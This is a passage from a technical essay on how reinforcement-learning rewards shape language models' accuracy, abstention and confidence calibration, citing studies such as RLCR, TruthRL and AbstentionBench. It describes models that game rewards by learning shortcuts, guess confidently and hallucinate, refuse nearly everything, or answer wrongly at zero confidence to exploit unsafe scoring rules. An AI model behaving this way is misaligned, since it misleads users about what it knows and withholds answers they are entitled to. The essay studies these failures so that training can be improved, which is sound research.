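The theorem still holds in the second row, but the average difference in reward is small and the rewards are noisy. A quarter of the sound rollouts reach a wrong answer and get −1.44, while 60% of the unsound ones reach a right answer and get +0.69, so it takes many rollouts to detect the difference. The last row could describe a model that remembers the answers to most of its training questions. If recall is right 95% of the time and weighing the documents is right 85% of the time, training teaches the model to stop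 weighing them.

Outcome rewards suit mathematics because flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right number, so sound reasoning is rewarded much more often. They are less suited to questions about conflicting sources. If a fire has two possible causes that are equally likely at the outset, a coin toss names the right one half the time, and careful weighing can do only as well as the evidence allows. With a single source that is right 80% of the time, careful weighing is right 80% of the time and guessing 50%, which gives sound rollouts an expected advantage of +0.31 if they make up half the group. With a source that is right 60% of the time, that advantage falls to +0.10. The training signal is therefore weakest when the evidence is doubtful, which is when a model most needs to learn how far to trust it.

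Outcome rewards have even less effect on blind trust. A model that treats the 60% source as certain names the same cause as a model that gives the source 60% confidence. Both are right equally often, so they earn the same average reward, and training on such questions will not favour the better-calibrated one.

The theorem also averages over every kind of unsound reasoning, which can hide a successful shortcut. By the same algebra, any habit that is right a fraction $s$ of the time has an expected advantage of $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, so GRPO reinforces any habit that is right more often than the group average. In the first row of the table, where that average is 55%, suppose a fifth of the unsound rollouts always trust the longer document, which works 80% of the time, and the rest guess and are right 5% of the time. Unsound reasoning as a whole is still right 20% of the time and has a negative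 expected advantage, but trusting the longer document has an expected advantage of +0.50. Training starts to suppress this shortcut only once the group average passes 80%. It would never suppress a shortcut that worked 95% of the time, because sound reasoning in this example is right only 90% of the time.

### Evidence from mathematics

Wen and colleagues tested their claim by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which had no reinforcement learning, with a version trained by RLVR. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at every problem. The usual measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt has the right answer. On that measure, the base model catches up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows, and sometimes overtakes it. Other researchers had concluded from such results that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

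When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The untrained model had often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, ran it several times on each solution, and checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand.

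They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning behind them. This share rose from the earliest steps, as the theorem predicts. But after 180 steps, when nearly every rollout on the easier training questions had the right answer, a substantial fraction still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little about those flaws, because every advantage is zero when every rollout in a group has the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail, since a bias from pretraining may happen to produce right answers and training could then reinforce it.

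Such evidence is harder to interpret when a benchmark is contaminated, because a model whose pretraining text contained the test problems may answer correctly from memory. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out for their two easier benchmarks, but the 2025 AIME problems appeared after the base model's pretraining data ended.

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that contamination and unequal testing conditions have inflated many reported gains. Several of the gains they re-examined shrank or vanished when the models being compared had the same number of attempts and the data were clean. They also retested a small model from the Nemotron series, averaging its scores across 32 attempts per problem. It scored 39.3% on Minerva, below the published 48.0%, but 85.7% on another benchmark, above the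 published 79.3%. They still consider RLVR valuable and the progress real.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Weighing evidence well sometimes leads to the conclusion that it does not settle the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong scoring never favours saying so. They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, whatever the model believes about the answer key. A model that knows nothing about somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date, so its expected score is higher if it guesses than if it admits ignorance.

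Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss evaluations, but RLVR uses the same scoring as a training signal. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one guesses. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0, and so are the advantages. When guesses at a question are right one time in a hundred, the reward will therefore usually have no effect and occasionally push the model hard towards guessing, but it will never push the model towards abstaining. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model helps preserve any habit of abstaining the model started with.

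Evaluations also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score below a passable answer that contains invented facts. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods). Evaluations affect models through developers, who choose data and training methods partly by benchmark scores.

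A model with a search tool must still choose between guessing and abstaining when the search fails, so the argument still applies. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the pretraining data contain no errors, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once. This result applies to models whose probabilities match their training data, and a model can avoid these errors by abstaining. Later training could teach it to abstain, but a binary reward gives it no incentive to do so.

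*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example of a benchmark favouring the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

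*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues do not experimentally separate the two causes they name for invented answers: abstaining earns nothing, and the model cannot retrieve the fact. The distinction matters to a trainer because a model that cannot tell when it is ignorant will keep making mistakes even under a better reward. The 2026 study proposes comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, which keeps the model's ability roughly constant while changing what counts as an honest answer.

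### Guessing after training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. It draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a user says a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. The researchers made other questions by deleting necessary facts from standard mathematics and science problems. A language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

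Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on questions they should not have answered, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or declined. However, both reasoning models had learned from written examples of reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward.

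More direct evidence comes from Tulu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on example responses and then on preferences between responses mostly improved abstention, while the RLVR stage then made it worse. But on questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on examples. They suggest that rewarding clear-cut answers affects how a model handles questions that have none, though they did not test this explanation separately.

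Inability alone does not explain these failures. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention just by adding a prompt that described when to abstain, although they doubt that this gives a model any deeper ability to reason about uncertainty.

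*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) named this problem, and Tu and colleagues, reviewing research on it, report that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR. In their own comparison on factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but only modestly accurate on the extra questions it answered. Tu and colleagues warn about the loss of abstention, yet their results mark fewer unanswered questions as better.

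Results for smaller models suggest that reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the drop in unanswered questions. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version fine-tuned on reasoning examples from R1 left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. At 14 billion parameters, the corresponding numbers were 1,136, 102 and 103. Nearly all of the drop therefore appears after fine-tuning on the reasoning examples. Those examples may pass on R1's readiness to answer, or they may contain few refusals. The count also includes responses without a recognisable answer, so some of the drop may come from better formatting.

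Training on examples can also produce the opposite failure. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked reasoning models about news from August to December 2025, after their training data ended. Models fine-tuned on reasoning examples refused almost indiscriminately. They refused 77% of these questions and 74% of questions about 2023, which their training data covered, and they answered almost none correctly in either period. Models trained with GRPO refused questions about the later events less often than the models they were built from, but refused harmless ethics questions more often. A trainer who looked only at refusal rates on unanswerable questions would rank the models fine-tuned on reasoning examples highest.

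Long answers give a model many more chances to guess. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions requiring detailed factual answers. DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated 10 percentage points more than DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B hallucinated 13 points more than Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy, but their comparison does not establish the cause.

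Checking every claim instead of one final answer creates other shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that were true, the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, because an answer with one correct fact scored as well as an answer with fifty. When the reward also counted detail, the model could still add irrelevant facts. Asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, a model in one early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and then recited true facts about immigration law. Adding a third component for relevance and overall quality largely solved the problem. The resulting model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more factual detail.

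### Wrong answers and abstentions in deployed models

A 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how often four commercial reasoning models guessed. They asked each model the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA without telling it how they would score the answers. They then tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from their scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

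| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but when it failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer only about half the time. The other three models did so at least 85% of the time. Frequent guessing is therefore not inevitable in a reasoning model, though the experiment cannot show which part of each company's training made the difference. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since released successors, so these figures do not describe current models.

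The check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5, so the models' answers contained usable signs of uncertainty that the models ordinarily did not act on. But the check also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because it withheld some correct answers. A developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues then told the models the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. When the rule was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than declining every question.

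## Rewarding abstention and accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward favours guessing because an error costs no more than an admission of ignorance. The obvious remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is:

$$p - k(1-p)$$

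This expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. The threshold is 50% when $k$ is 1, 75% when $k$ is 3 and 90% when $k$ is 9, so a trainer can set $k$ by deciding how sure the model should be before it answers. In the mill fire example, if lightning and the boiler room are equally likely at the outset and $k$ is 3, a model with one source that is right 80% of the time should answer, and a model whose only source is right 60% of the time should abstain.

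In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set $k$ to 1 and used GRPO to train two small models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. A larger language model judged the answers. The table shows average results on CRAG and three other benchmarks for one of the trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 8% |
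| Right-or-wrong reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Reward with a penalty for errors | 44% | 19% | 37% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the penalty lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 8. If the two models differed only in which questions they declined, the model trained with the penalty would have got about a fifth of the declined questions right, well below the 50% threshold. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained without the penalty was wrong on nearly all of them.

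A bigger penalty does not always make training more cautious, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If one of eight rollouts guesses and the rest abstain, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether the penalty $k$ is 1, 3 or 9. On average, training in such groups therefore reinforces any guess that is right more than half the time, whatever the penalty. Skipping the division, as Chen and colleagues did in their work on factual answers, restores the threshold that the penalty was meant to set.

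### Refusing everything

A model that abstains on every question makes no errors and always receives a reward of 0, which is the best it can do if none of its answers would clear the threshold. This behavior is also hard to train away, because when every rollout in a group abstains, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no signal to start answering again.

Wei and colleagues produced something close to this by replacing the language model that judged answers with a program that checked for an exact match with the answer key. On CRAG, the model trained this way answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. The program had marked many correct answers wrong because their wording differed from the key's. Answers that were usually right were therefore usually scored as wrong, so abstaining earned more reward.

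Blanket refusal can also be reasonable when questions are very hard. Without retrieved documents, a Qwen model trained on the right-or-wrong reward answered 13% of questions correctly and 85% incorrectly on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. The same model trained with the penalty answered 4% correctly and 5% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. It lost nearly three-quarters of its correct answers, but a model with a 13% chance of success should abstain when the threshold is 50%.

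In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) base the penalty for a wrong answer on the model's record before training. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that training only to maximise correct answers eliminates refusals of answerable questions, while training only to minimise wrong answers makes the model refuse them all. Their "geometric" reward balances the two goals. Let $x_0$ be the share of questions the model handled correctly before training and $y_0$ the share it got wrong. A correct answer earns $y_0$, a wrong one loses $x_0$, and refusing an answerable question earns 0. Refusing a question that the documents cannot answer counts as correct.

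Responding to an answerable question is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$, which is the starting model's success rate excluding its mistaken refusals. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B started with 54% correct and 33% wrong, which gives a threshold of 62%. Qwen2.5-7B started with 59% correct and 16% wrong, which gives 78%. A model that starts with a higher success rate must be more confident for responding to be worthwhile.

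The evidence that the geometric reward beats a fixed penalty is weak. Across three benchmarks with a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82.8% of the time and wrong 14.4% after ordinary GRPO. With the geometric reward alone, those figures were 79.8% and 8.8%, and with TruthRL's fixed reward they were 82.2% and 9.3%. Gui and colleagues rank methods by the share correct minus $x_0/y_0$ times the share wrong. Their reward contains the same trade-off, but the two rewards still tied at about 43 on this measure. FaithRL did better than both only when it also checked the reasoning steps.

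### From one threshold to all of them

Different users need different confidence thresholds. Someone writing a pub quiz would accept a guess about the mill that an insurer would reject. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to follow the stated threshold. For each mathematics question, they drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, told the model its value, and deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for an error.

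The model learned to refuse more, but it hardly reacted to the threshold. It refused too often even when errors carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers when the prompt required certainty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. The penalties were extreme, since an error loses 99 points at a threshold of 0.99 and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. The experiment also used GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards, and this may have reduced the difference between mild and severe penalties.

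Their second attempt removed the threshold from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the training program works out what would have happened at every possible threshold, counting the model as answering wherever $q$ is at least $t$ and as abstaining elsewhere. To keep the rewards bounded, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, which leaves the threshold at $t$. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns:

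$$q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

A wrong answer given with confidence $q$ earns $-q^2$. At 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns $-0.64$. A user can then choose any confidence threshold after training and ignore answers below it.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. It was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% after training on a right-or-wrong reward. Its confidence also better distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the right-or-wrong reward and 0.5 for chance.

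They then tested the model, which had trained only on mathematics, on factual questions from SimpleQA. Training had raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and lowered a smoothed version of the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers even where knowledge does not. Calibration did improve, but the model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, and an error of 0.46 means it was still far too confident. Stating 6% confidence for every answer would have brought that error close to zero.

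### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reached the same reward by a shorter route and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They took the ordinary reward and subtracted the Brier score:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is:

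$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows both incentives. Stating the true chance of success gives an expected reward of $p^2$, and misstating it lowers the expected reward by the square of the error. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Unlike the event in a forecast, the cause of a fire in 1911 is already fixed, so $p$ describes how often answers based on such evidence are correct.

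RLCR therefore penalises a kind of blind trust that a right-or-wrong reward does not. If a source is right 60% of the time, a model that gives the source's answers with full confidence earns an average reward of 0.20, while one that gives them with 60% confidence earns 0.36.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, in equal proportions, and kept the total at eight, so the model had to judge whether it had enough information. In each rollout, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The table compares the results with those of the untrained model, ordinary RLVR, and RLVR with a second model trained to predict whether each answer was right.

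| | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: correct | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

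The figures for RLVR on HotpotQA match those of a model that always claims complete certainty. Such a model would be overconfident by 37 points if it were right 63% of the time, and its confidence would not help anyone identify its errors. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, ordinary RLVR made calibration worse than before training, and RLCR cut the error by about half.

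Most of the gain came from the reward, and only a small part came from asking for an analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instructions, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's, and it used fewer than half as many tokens.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In another experiment, where the training data was mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy. However, the second model was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

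### When a wrong answer earns more

There is an easy way to be perfectly calibrated, which is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. With RLCR this earns 0, and an honest attempt earns $p^2$, so cheating never pays. Other combinations of the same ingredients lack this protection. The logarithmic score, for example, is also a proper scoring rule. It adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes:

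$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. If its chance of success is $p = 0.6$, an honest attempt earns 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. An honest attempt breaks even when the chance of success is about 65%. Raising the bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic score has no lower limit. The Brier score is bounded, so a large enough bonus does remove the threshold. But if a trainer doubles the Brier penalty to encourage calibration without raising the bonus, an honest attempt earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

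Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The model has no incentive to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose if and only if:

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

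The equation ensures that, at honest confidence, a small increase in $c$ gains exactly as much from right answers as it loses from wrong ones. The first inequality means that extra confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The last condition ensures that effort to improve $p$ doesn't reduce the expected reward. At honest confidence, a small increase in $p$ changes the expected reward at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$, so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, checking this at zero is enough.

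RLCR barely passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty makes it fail, since a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score also fails because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward passes because it ignores stated confidence, so a model can't gain by misstating it. If the shared ratio is below zero, reporting confidence honestly is the only best choice. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward that meets their conditions is an average of abstention rewards over some mix of thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Wu and colleagues' calculation is the case where all thresholds have equal weight.

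Tan and colleagues then trained small models with safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

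As the theory predicts, the unsafe rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where success was least likely, and the logarithmic score did more damage than the doubled penalty. However, the break-even points do not predict all of the damage. On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise solve about half the time, but on another set they did little harm. Limiting the logarithmic score's range and giving it less weight prevented the collapse.

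Some of the models that gave up wrote "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the trainer wanted. With a doubled Brier penalty, the model gets the most reward on average by making an honest attempt when it has more than a 50% chance of being right and saying "Unknown" otherwise. TruthRL aims to teach the same rule. But a user who would rather have a best guess marked "20%" loses information. Tan and colleagues leave open which response is better when the necessary evidence is missing.

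### The cost in accuracy

The best policy under RLCR loses no accuracy, but training may not reach it. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics, and it scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with ordinary RLVR. A Llama model trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with RLVR.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trace the loss to a conflict between the two parts of the update. In an overconfident model, improving calibration means making confident rollouts less likely. If confident rollouts are also more often correct, as they assume, the same change makes correct answers less likely. The two aims conflict only while the model is overconfident, but ordinary RLVR makes overconfidence worse. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence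 on a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

The shape of the reward may also contribute. RLCR's expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so raising $p$ from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Raising $p$ from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR. RLCR therefore gives a model less reason to improve on problems it rarely solves. One reward that Tan and colleagues classify as safe provides about half as much incentive as RLCR when $p$ is small. On easy problems in one mathematics set, a model trained with that reward scored 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for the right-or-wrong reward.

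One solution is to train the answer and the confidence separately. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the words that state the model's confidence. It can use the logarithmic score safely because changing the confidence can't make the answer wrong. It caps the confidence just short of 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite. This method doesn't change how accurate the model's answers are.

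Ma and colleagues improve both at once by rewarding the reasoning and the confidence separately, with each reward applied only to its own tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and reduced ECE from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128. Their confidence reward compares the stated confidence partly with whether the answer was right and partly with the whole group's success rate. The group's rate is a steadier target than a single result, but it measures how hard the question is more than whether a given answer is right. In the earlier example about the mill's workforce, the group's rate sets the same 25% target for the rollout that compared the sources and was right, the one that picked the middle figure, and the six that were wrong.

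### Telling cases apart

Suppose a model answers 60% of its questions correctly and always states 60% confidence. Its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second, equally accurate model states 90% confidence for half the questions and 30% for the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its stated confidence. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. RLCR would give the first model an average reward of 0.36 and the second 0.45. The AUROC is 0.50 for the first model and 0.81 for the second.

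The second model can discriminate, which means that its confidence separates the answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. RLCR does reward this. If $p$ varies from question to question, a model that states the right confidence each time earns the average of $p^2$, which is:

$$\overline{p^2} = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

A model that always states its overall accuracy $\bar{p}$ earns only the first term. The reward for discrimination is therefore the variance of $p$, which is 0.09 in this example.

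However, an overconfident model usually gains first and most from being less confident about everything. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. Stating 63% confidence every time would have reduced the score from 0.37 to 0.23, so a uniform cut in confidence could have produced about 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 shows that the model also learned to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

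ECE can fall even when a model expresses confidence the same way as before. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigns to the word stating its decision. Most of these probabilities stayed close to 1 after GRPO, but Qwen3-8B's ECE on a set of science questions fell from 0.07 to 0.05 because its accuracy rose from 92% to 94%. A model that is nearly always right can be fully confident in every answer and still have a low calibration error. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the spread of confidence scores as well as ECE, because a user can do little with scores that are all about the same.

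Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, extends RLCR by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward is lower if this confidence differs from the confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. On six benchmarks unlike the mathematics used to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model's ECE was 0.49 before training, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC. Its AUROC was 0.53, 0.54 and 0.54. The model had become much less overconfident but was hardly better at recognising its errors. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC raised the AUROC somewhat more, from 0.65 to 0.69. The method doesn't check the reasoning itself, so a lucky guess earns the full reward if the model declares complete confidence in both its answer and its reasoning.

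Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) sample solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tune the model on the correct ones, without reinforcement learning. They also train it to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether each solution, right or wrong, is correct. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Training improved the AUROC to 0.64 but worsened the ECE to 0.30.

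This training worsened the model's ECE but made its confidence more useful. Yeom and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a model's confidence scores by one factor, and the ECE dropped to 0.08. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC. A trainer can therefore fix poor calibration afterwards with a few hundred labelled examples, but has to teach discrimination during training.

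Calibrated skepticism requires a model to distinguish more reliable sources from less reliable ones, but the reward for doing so may be small. Suppose half the training questions about the mill come with a source that is right 90% of the time, and half with one that is right 60% of the time. A model that states 100% confidence in both sources earns an average RLCR reward of 0.50. If it states 75% confidence in both, it earns 0.5625, and if it states 90% confidence in the first and 60% in the second, it earns 0.585. Lowering confidence uniformly therefore adds 0.0625, nearly three times the further 0.0225 from telling the sources apart. A trainer can increase the reward for telling them apart by using sources that differ more in reliability. With sources that are right 95% and 55% of the time, the average accuracy is still 75%, but telling them apart adds 0.04.

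RLCR's reward does not depend on how the model tells easy questions from hard ones. If the easy questions in a training set come with two documents and the hard ones with five, the model can earn as much reward by counting documents as by reading them. In the HotpotQA experiment, a model could do well by noticing that a relevant paragraph was missing. A missing paragraph is a sensible reason for doubt, but the remaining irrelevant paragraphs were not false accounts of the same event, so the model never had to decide which source to believe.

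Rewarding honest confidence does not stop a model from relying on memory either. In the earlier example, where recall is right 95% of the time and weighing the documents is right 85% of the time, recall earns 0.10 more on average under the ordinary reward and 0.18 more (0.95² − 0.85²) under RLCR.

A shortcut can also look like good judgment. If inspectors' reports are right 90% of the time in the training set and family memoirs 60% of the time, a model can earn the full reward for discrimination by learning those two numbers. It would then give 90% confidence even to a report by an inspector the mill owner had paid.

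## Training on forecasts of uncertain events

A model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Suppose workers at a textile mill are on strike, and a model must estimate the probability that they will be back at work by Friday. The owner says a deal is close, the union says the two sides are far apart, and a local reporter has learned that the mill ordered cotton for Monday. The model has to decide how far to trust each of them, and on Friday anyone can check what happened. For these reasons, forecasting looks like the best task for using a verifiable reward to teach a model to weigh evidence. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, provide thousands of questions with recorded outcomes, and their prices show what probability the bettors gave each event.

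The outcome answers the forecast question but doesn't show which source was honest. If the strike ends on Thursday night, the owner may have been telling the truth, or he may have been bluffing and then given in.

### The noise in a single outcome

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that a strike will end by Friday, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the strike ends, a forecast of 1.0 has a loss of 0 and the honest forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09. If it continues, the losses are 1 and 0.49, respectively. The overconfident forecast therefore scores better 70% of the time, even though its expected loss is higher (0.30 versus 0.21).

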